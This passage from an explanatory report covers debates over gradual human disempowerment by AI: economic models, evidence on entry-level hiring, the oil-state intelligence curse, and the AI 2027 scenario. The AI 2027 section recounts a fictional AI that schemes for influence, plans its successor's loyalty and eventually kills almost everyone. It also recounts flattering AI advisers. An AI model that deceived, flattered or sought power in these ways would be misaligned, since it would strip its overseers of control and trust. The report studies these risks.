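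This is a good reason to distrust any single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all of them will fail. Tom Davidson, a researcher who spent a couple of days on the paper, asked in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), why three institutions that start out fairly well aligned wouldn't keep one another aligned. He read the paper as saying that people first lose economic power and then everything else, and he thought that if they kept the money, they would probably keep the rest. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that each institution has its own reasons to replace people. One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that the greatest danger may be cultural, if people come to believe that handing power to AI quickly is good.

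### Would people still own everything?

Davidson accepts that wages will disappear. But if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone with enough computing power can make more copies to compete for the work. Pay then falls to roughly the cost of running the software, which leaves the AI almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Owners don't need to supervise anything to stay competitive, since an AI can invest for them.

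In the discussion under the post, Kulveit replied that it is hard to hold a stake in the whole economy while new technology is transforming it. Property and taxes also depend on the state, which people would have to rely on more than before. Another participant explained this greater reliance by comparing a worker, who can earn more if she loses her savings, with a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension. Kulveit added that people may not control money collected in their name. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes, but the King has very little say in how the government spends them.

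One participant disputed Davidson's claim that competition would push AI wages down to running costs. The participant argued that by the same logic no corporation could grow, because competition would force it to spend all its revenue on costs, but some corporations earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way, but expected them to come close.

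Davidson is right that the paper does not show how most of the money would pass from human owners to AI systems. Its economic argument more plausibly leads to a few very rich owners and a large majority without income, and Davidson agrees that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. He guesses that everyone losing power after the technical problem of alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critch is far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate, also a personal judgement, of a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result.

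A machinist who owns no shares loses her income whether the money goes to a few owners or to software, so the difference may not matter much to her.

### Formal power

People would also keep their legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by pointing out that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson asks how the presidents of the United States and China or the heads of the AI companies could lose power if their AI systems did what these leaders wanted.

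Kulveit doubts that formal power remains real power. The British government, for example, does much in the name of a king who doesn't decide it. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, and the history fits a violent struggle at least as well as a gradual loss of power. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both fought their parliaments and were executed, and later British kings gave way with these examples in mind.

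Kulveit's stronger argument is that a government's AI must be loyal to someone or something. If it obeys the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would fight that. If it serves the institution, no particular person controls it, and the officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, as at stage 5 of the handover. Davidson asks why those officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people.

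Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and is not terrible at resolving conflicts between those wants. He thinks disempowerment could happen even with such AI. He agrees that it could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson is much less worried even under Kulveit's weaker definition, so the definition explains only some of their disagreement.

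### Would honest advisers warn people?

The objection to Critch's story that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time also applies here. Davidson raises it too, and adds that the AI could help leaders negotiate an agreement.

A participant who was otherwise sympathetic to this idea asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. Davidson then described a scenario in which good advice is scarce. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies sell it, persuade themselves that it is truthful and use it in their own offices. A minority pays for honest AI, and everyone else feels insulted by its warnings. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AI must be accurate wherever people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects.

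One of the paper's authors thought that leaders might hear the warning and go ahead anyway. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each person who accepted such a bargain would put pressure on the others to do the same.

Good advice can also weaken the person who takes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this mathematically. Its measure of disempowerment at time t is

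D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

Here V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser, and E[V(t)] is what they can expect with one, both judged by the goals they had at the start. If the supplier's founder could have made $1 million alone and expects $800,000 with the adviser, the loss is $200,000. If she expects $1.2 million, the measure is negative and the adviser has helped her. Under the model's assumptions, the amount she could still secure by ignoring the adviser falls as its influence grows, even though her goals haven't changed. A fixed cap on its influence would limit this part of the loss.

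### Can governments share out the income?

In several economic models in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), power moves from workers and traditional owners to AI-controlled capital along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Taxation and cooperative ownership reduce how much power AI-controlled capital ends up with, and the shift takes longer in models where machines can't fully replace labour. These are model results, not forecasts, but they suggest that the outcome depends on policy.

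Timing may matter as much as the tax itself. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. To get around the shifted burden, Davidson proposes that the state use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes and would not need a new government payment each year, but they would still depend on the state to respect their property.

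### Tests and criticism

No experiment can reproduce the whole argument, but researchers have tested one part of it, that AI can serve its user well and still leave other people worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed an AI assistant, its user and a bystander in simulated grid worlds and measured whether the bystander lost the ability to affect what happened. Letting the assistant intervene directly raised the rate to its highest, 96% of the generated settings, when the assistant was trying to work out the user's goal. It lowered the rate to its lowest, 27%, when the assistant was trying to increase the user's power to act, so a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The experiment shows that AI can help each user without helping everyone, but its percentages are weak evidence about companies, because in a real economy the bystander could hire an assistant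 too.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use chatbots in practice. It counts relying on AI as disempowering only if the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements or actions that aren't really their own. The paper connects this to the economy by hypothesizing that teams of people and AI could outcompete purely human teams if they produce work that is cheaper or better but departs from human values. More and more important work would then depart from those values.

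Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper more harshly on sociological grounds, objecting that its feedback only makes things worse and its society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect. Just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank, fear of losing control to AI could set off strikes, political movements or open conflict long before the loss occurred. Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or jump. This makes a smooth decline less likely, although conflict could also hasten the handover if governments automated their security forces to contain it.

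### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their first step is to measure AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends unsupervised, how much popular media people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that, even for military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

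Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own and tax AI revenue to support people and their work. The authors expect these measures to delay the problem at best. Each one reduces profits, so companies will look for ways around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the person they represent. Their most ambitious proposal is research into keeping a whole civilisation of people and AI systems aligned, though they admit they don't yet have a clear picture of success.

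Davidson objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also allows that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly. The founder of the parts supplier, for instance, might gladly stop approving steel orders if she could still decide what the company was for.

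Davidson would also leave most of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and better AI to help them. That is reasonable if the problem stays reversible. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would meanwhile be losing the wages, votes and public debate they would use to respond.

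## What happens to people once companies no longer need their work?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what would happen if companies and governments stopped needing people's work. They describe how a large company might replace its staff from the most junior upwards, which they call pyramid replacement. They then discuss the intelligence curse, comparing AI income with oil income.

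### From fewer juniors to no employees

Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine running a large company. In the 2000s, it buys laptops for its analysts. The analysts get more done, but nobody can give a laptop a task in plain English, so the company still needs them. In 2030, an AI lab releases a system that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better. The system costs $10,000 a year for each employee's work it does, a saving of at least 80%. After a year's trial, the company finds that keeping people involved slows the system down and makes the results worse.

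Large white-collar firms have many juniors and few executives. Each year some people leave, retire or get promoted, so the firm hires graduates to fill the junior jobs. It gives them the simplest tasks, which teach them how the company works. When cheap AI arrives, the firm can ignore it, fire the juniors, or stop replacing those who move on. Drago and Laine expect most firms to stop hiring, because the first systems will have faults and mass layoffs look bad.

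A hiring freeze can shrink a department quickly. If a firm has 300 analysts and a third of them leave or move up each year, it will have 200 after one year, 133 after two and 89 after three, without firing anyone.

| Pyramid stage | Human staff | What AI can do | Nearest handover stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry-level hiring falls | Entry-level work, with some faults | 2 |
| 2 | Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring one layer up falls | Work for longer without help | 2 |
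| 3 | Entry-level staff are gone, and management begins to shrink | Entry-level work better without people, and some harder tasks | Between 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Mainly senior managers and top executives remain | Almost every role | 3 |
| 5 | Only the top executives remain | All the intellectual work | 4 |
| 6 | No employees remain | Run the company, including its strategy | 5 |

In Drago and Laine's scenario, large layoffs begin at the third pyramid stage, though some firms wait for a recession or a bad quarter so they can announce the layoffs as cost-cutting. By the fourth stage, shareholders expect another round because competitors have already made theirs. At the fifth, the executives conclude that the firm needs only executives. Finally, the board notices that the chief executive forgets things and can't keep track of everything the company does, while the AI can keep track of it all.

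This last step is the most speculative part of the account, which applies it to a small number of firms. Long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. Regulation, unions, sceptical investors, high costs or weak competition could slow the earlier stages too. Programmers may lose their jobs before salespeople of the same rank, so each department can be pictured as a separate pyramid. Firms that depend on prestige or personal relationships may keep their senior people longer. The account fits small firms and factories less well, including the parts supplier, where most of the staff work on the shop floor.

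The early stages also depend on the later ones. A firm that trains no juniors will eventually run short of experienced managers, unless AI can do their jobs by then. If AI stopped improving at the second stage, firms would have to start hiring graduates again.

### Has entry-level hiring fallen?

By 2026 there was evidence in the United States of something like the first stage. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

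From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

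The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because departures rose. Base pay showed no similar change. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly get AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The data therefore show no sign of the later stages across the economy.

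It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points worse after adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates. Education may explain part of the gap independently of AI, but AI may also affect occupations with more graduates more strongly, since it is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

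On the other hand, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, looked at college majors instead, rating each major's exposure to AI by the jobs its recent graduates usually took. The US Census Bureau's edition reports that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. By comparison, graduating into a large recession has typically cut first-year earnings by about 10%. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, makes the same comparison,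 especially for computer science graduates. Most of the damage from a recession fades within about seven years, whereas pyramid replacement would leave later graduates with even fewer openings.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

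In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the missing 1.5 million jobs.

A lasting freeze on office hiring would affect a large part of a generation. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, about 63% of employed American graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business and financial occupations. But these occupations include nursing and teaching, where software cannot replace people as easily as it can replace analysts.

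### Would wages collapse?

Drago and Laine expect the losses to spread from offices to the rest of the economy as robots improve, and they expect wages to plummet. They cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, although in one version of it wages fall sharply and later recover. They also cite Matthew Barnett, who guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045. Barnett gives three reasons. AI could add so many workers that capital becomes the scarce input and labour loses value. Owners of land and other things in fixed supply could take a growing share of output. And AI systems can work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

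Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion about wages. The Yale economist models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to review a contract, and a computer needs 500 units of compute to do the same. Each hour the lawyer works saves 500 units, so nobody will pay her more than 500 units cost. Once AI does this work too, her wage settles at

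W = A × α

where A is the output that one more unit of compute can produce. If she can do several kinds of work, she earns most from the one that takes the most compute to replace.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and moving goods, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does every kind of it, though people may do some alongside AI. Some supplementary work might still be done only by people, but this would not protect their pay, since employers would leave it to them only while they cost less than the compute needed to replace them.

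A limit on wages doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. In Drago and Laine's example, the $10,000 AI system would limit a junior analyst's pay to about $10,000. If AI could do every job at a fifth of the old cost, competition would bring prices down to about a fifth of their old level, and $10,000 would buy about what $50,000 bought before. But if AI replaced only junior analysts, most prices would hardly change and the analysts would be much poorer.

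Restrepo proves that total wages, measured by what they can buy, would stay at or above their level before AGI. If they fell below it, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn more than their current wages. But competitive markets in the model already employ everyone where they add most to output, so this gain is impossible.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Barnett points out that workers in the AGI-free zone would also need land, and that data centres might outbid them for it. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land would still rise together, but Barnett's objection remains serious because this would be little help to a worker who owns no land and rents her home.

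The total also doesn't show individual losses. If a shortage of compute slows automation, wages change gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can change wages suddenly. People whose work AI still can't do earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as AI can do their last remaining task.

Even if wages held up, their share of the economy would shrink towards zero. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of GDP can be no larger than

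H / (Q + H)

where H is the compute it would take to replace all human work and Q is now all the compute in the economy. Near the top of Restrepo's range, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so ten billion people would be worth 10²⁸. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, labour could receive at most about 1% of GDP. Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10²¹, so that point is still a long way off.

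In Restrepo's AGI economy, workers could be as well off as they are today while contributing almost nothing to growth. If half of them stopped working, it would make little noticeable difference, whereas today the economy would collapse. His account therefore weakens Drago and Laine's case that wages must collapse, but supports their second argument, about where governments and companies get their money.

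### From the resource curse to the intelligence curse

A government that taxes income collects more when its citizens earn more. Suppose it spends $120,000 on a child's education, and the child later pays $200,000 more in tax as a result. Ignoring interest, the government gains $80,000. If AI cut the extra tax to $40,000, the government would lose $80,000 on the same education. It might still pay for schools because voters wanted them or because officials cared about children.

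Drago and Laine think states build schools, roads and reliable courts largely because of this kind of return. Companies have a similar motive. Silicon Valley firms offered high salaries, free meals and laundry because they needed programmers who could easily find work elsewhere.

Rentier states live mainly on rents, which are income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field. A state that lives on oil needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, but it gains much less by educating everyone else. The resource curse is the tendency of rentier states to neglect their citizens' welfare and productivity.

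The intelligence curse applies the same reasoning to AI. AI developers would collect rents from the companies that use their systems to replace workers, and governments would tax both. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but they would need money to pay for a school.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies and their business customers reached levels similar to oil's in those countries.

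People who warn of an intelligence curse expect it to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries. Their rulers also need people to serve as soldiers and officials, but AI might replace people in those roles.

### What happened in the oil states

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask why the two regimes treated their people so differently. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

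Mortality fell by almost the same absolute amount in both countries, but by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. Oman ended far below the Middle Eastern average of 32, and Equatorial Guinea ended above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Child mortality, unlike infant mortality, usually includes deaths after the first year, so using the same measure for both countries would probably widen the gap.

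Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers provide welfare when they fear an organised movement that could take over the central government. Oman faced such threats in the 1960s and 1970s. Welfare can win people away from the movement, and oil money lets a ruler pay for it without giving up much of his own wealth. A separatist revolt doesn't prompt the same spending, because schools and clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

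In a statistical comparison of countries, oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher in the following 15 years than oil states that faced none. The results for primary schools were mixed, and the positive effect on welfare appeared only in oil-rich countries.

The comparison with oil states supports part of the intelligence curse argument. Eibl and Hertog also expect rulers who face no threat of revolt to enrich themselves and provide little. But rulers who do face one can have political reasons to look after people whose work they don't need. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat, and that a ruler who makes concessions can later withdraw them. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to be more lasting, because cutting it gives the opposition something to organise around.

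Norway is the best counterexample to a simple resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Drago and Laine credit good government, because Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Few states start that way. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage.

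Political scientists disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. In 2001 Michael Ross argued that oil income promotes authoritarian rule. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that there was no robust relationship between oil rents and democracy. Others attribute the pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

Most studies find that resource rents go with worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of these studies compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. Suppose oil raises a country's income from $3,000 to $20,000 per person, and it builds the hospitals of a typical $6,000 country. Its hospitals will look bad beside those of other $20,000 countries, even though they are better than they would have been without the oil. A few studies try to avoid this error, and they find that resources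 improve human development.

The record of oil-producing countries therefore gives good reason to worry about poor autocracies that come to depend on AI income, but it is much weaker evidence that rich democracies would abandon their citizens.

### How AI differs from oil

Oil is already in the ground, so whoever controls the field can collect rents for decades, whereas an AI developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, and the rents may go to the owners of chips, land and power stations instead. This weakens the comparison between AI developers and owners of oil fields, but it does not restore workers' bargaining power. In Restrepo's model, markets are fully competitive, and most income still goes to the owners of compute.

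Voters in rich democracies also start with powers that the people of Equatorial Guinea never had. They already have schools and pensions, and they can vote out a government that tries to take them away. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to break the curse, but they doubt it will be enough, because few states are as well governed as Norway. Voters' power has limits. In 2021 the United States temporarily expanded its child tax credit, which sharply reduced child poverty, but Congress let the expansion lapse.

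Supporting people could also become cheaper. If paying everyone a basic income takes 30% of today's output, the same income would take 3% if output grew tenfold. A government or a few rich owners might then support everyone without giving up much. But if rents and land prices rose while the payments stayed the same, the payments would buy less.

Finally, the comparison with oil works only as long as people control AI, because the resource curse is about rulers who control a resource. Oil has no goals, but if AI systems pursued goals of their own, as in the production web, citizens would have to worry about the AI as well as its owners. Drago and Laine mention human extinction as the worst case. When a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that they avoided the subject, the reply was that catastrophes short of extinction were enough to justify work on alignment and on protecting society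 from AI attacks.

Drago and Laine base their remedies on the two ways out of the resource curse, good government and a more varied economy. They propose strengthening democratic institutions and spreading AI widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems that individual users control. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to concentrate control of AI in a few hands. They expect that without these changes, those who own capital when AI replaces labour will gain a permanent advantage.

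Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute, either through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource like land. Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, prefers to spend the gains on jobs in care, education and public services. As Irwin and Brown report, Sperling argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. But if companies no longer needed workers and the state were almost the only employer left, its workers would have few other offers to bargain with.

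## How do AI developers automate their own research staff in these stories?

The large company in Drago and Laine's account buys its AI from a laboratory. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory that automates itself first. OpenBrain, a fictional American company with roughly 3,000 employees, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who wrote about the ascended economy, rewrote the story to make it easier to read. When it came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach human level, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

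### From managers to spectators

In early 2026, OpenBrain's staff use a model called Agent-1 to write code. It solves well-defined problems very quickly but gets lost in long tasks, so the staff manage it carefully, as they would a scatterbrained employee.

Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", the judgement of what to study next and which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Every researcher now manages a team of AI agents. The company doesn't release Agent-2, partly because it is dangerous and partly because it is so useful for research.

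OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2. Agent-3 codes better than any person, and 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. The engineers keep their jobs because they still have better research judgment and can manage the copies. In May, the government requires security clearances under its contract with OpenBrain, and the company sidelines or fires some employees. Losing them sets the project back only somewhat because AI already does so much of the work.

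By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute. Some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, and others sit and watch the performance figures rise. The best researchers still have good ideas, and research would slow by 50% without them, but the AI often replies that it tested an idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers work in shifts around the clock because they know these are the last months in which their work will matter.

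In July, OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Other companies almost stop hiring programmers. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow what it is doing.

| Model | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Progress multiplier | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
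| Agent-1, early 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5, later 2 | Assign small tasks and check them |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Thousands by March | Not stated | 3 | Manage teams of agents |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 | Manage agents and choose research directions |
| Agent-3, June 2027 | 250,000 | Over 30 times | 10 | Give general feedback and try to keep up |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 | Watch, and approve major decisions |
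| Agent-5, from November 2027 | 400,000 | About 200 times by 2028 | Not stated | Approve what it recommends |

The last row applies only to the darker of the story's two endings.

### A company inside the company

By June 2027, the copies of Agent-3 form what the story calls a "giant corporation of AIs" inside OpenBrain, with its own subdivisions and managers. Running them takes 6% of the company's computing power, and their experiments take another 25%. Unlike a human organisation, this one can copy its best workers or merge what two of them have learned.

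Agent-3 also begins advising the executives on allocating resources and dealing with the government. They are sceptical at first, but defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. It tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose results are hard to judge.

In September, the employees oversee the AI roughly as a board of directors oversees a company. They receive reports and can object, but they don't know enough to direct the work. OpenBrain has gone from handover stage 2 to the border between stages 4 and 5 in about nine months.

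Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more reliably than honesty. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds signs of this and asks the company to stop using Agent-4. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, government representatives join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee.

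The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs the authorities' permission for major decisions, but they almost always give it. Robot factories then spread around the world while leaders and managers only appear to do their jobs, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, although it speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

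If two committee members changed their votes, one ending would turn into the other. In Critch's production web, by contrast, stopping any one company makes little difference because others take its place. OpenBrain is so far ahead that its own decisions matter, though fear of a rival makes it reluctant to stop.

### How the feedback loop works

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with people alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The measure includes the time experiments take, so it is lower than the speed-up in writing code.

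The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. In the story, better algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from using more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up at this point. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1), which the authors round to 5.

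Kokotajlo and colleagues date each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would take to reach it, then shortening that time to allow for AI help. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to develop each new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The second generation then takes 6 months, the third 3 months and the fourth 6 weeks. The whole series takes less than 24 months, however many generations follow.

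The result changes if something holds research back:

| Months needed for each generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing holds research back | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Three months of tests can't be shortened | 12 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Each generation is twice as hard as the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the second row, progress speeds up, but no generation can take less than three months. In the third, the AI gets better at research only as fast as research gets harder, so progress doesn't accelerate. The argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves AI, depends on research ability growing faster than the difficulty of research.

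*AI 2027* includes limits of this kind. If human researchers would run out of improvements after 5 to 10 years, AI making progress 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. It also says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

### What could break the loop?

Computing power is the main bottleneck in the story. In March 2027, the copies of Agent-3 supply as much coding work as 1.5 million of the best human coders, but research goes only four times as fast, because most ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need chips. By September, research is going 50 times as fast. OpenBrain doesn't have 50 times as many chips, so Agent-4 must learn far more from each experiment than people did. In the story, it does this through better judgement, which is one of the least certain steps in the scenario.

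Good judgement is harder to train than coding ability, since it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, identifies judgement as the main gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researchers' choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, so the improvement between the two models is more informative than the 64% figure.

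Anthropic also argues that AI can speed up research a great deal without exceptional judgement, because major new ideas are years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does this work, each researcher can direct much more of it. That is plausible, but people at such a company would still choose the direction, as at stage 4, rather than only watch.

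Checking the AI's work is the third bottleneck. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day, and Anthropic expects human review to slow its own research if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A company can remove this bottleneck by letting AI do the checking, as OpenBrain does, but then it has to trust the AI. Training also takes time. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI with a newly discovered method, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

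Anthropic doesn't think the trend is likely to stall, but includes the possibility among its three futures. Chips and electricity could run short, or good judgement might require an invention nobody has made yet. CFG's scenarios cover a similar range, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

### When would a company rather lose its engineers than its AI?

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has kept revising its forecast dates. In December 2025 it published the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company does not have to actually lay anyone off.

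The model relied on the time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects the data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

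Part of the change came from new measurements. After seeing data on newer models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, but this was a judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By mid-2026 the forecasts were slightly earlier again. The group had added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

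All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the main inputs for each, so they are not fully independent. A third forecaster in the group thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The group estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario was right that AI would take over much of the coding in early 2026. It was wrong about China, which by mid-2026 did not seem to have merged its AI companies into one national project.

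### Has AI sped up research at real laboratories?

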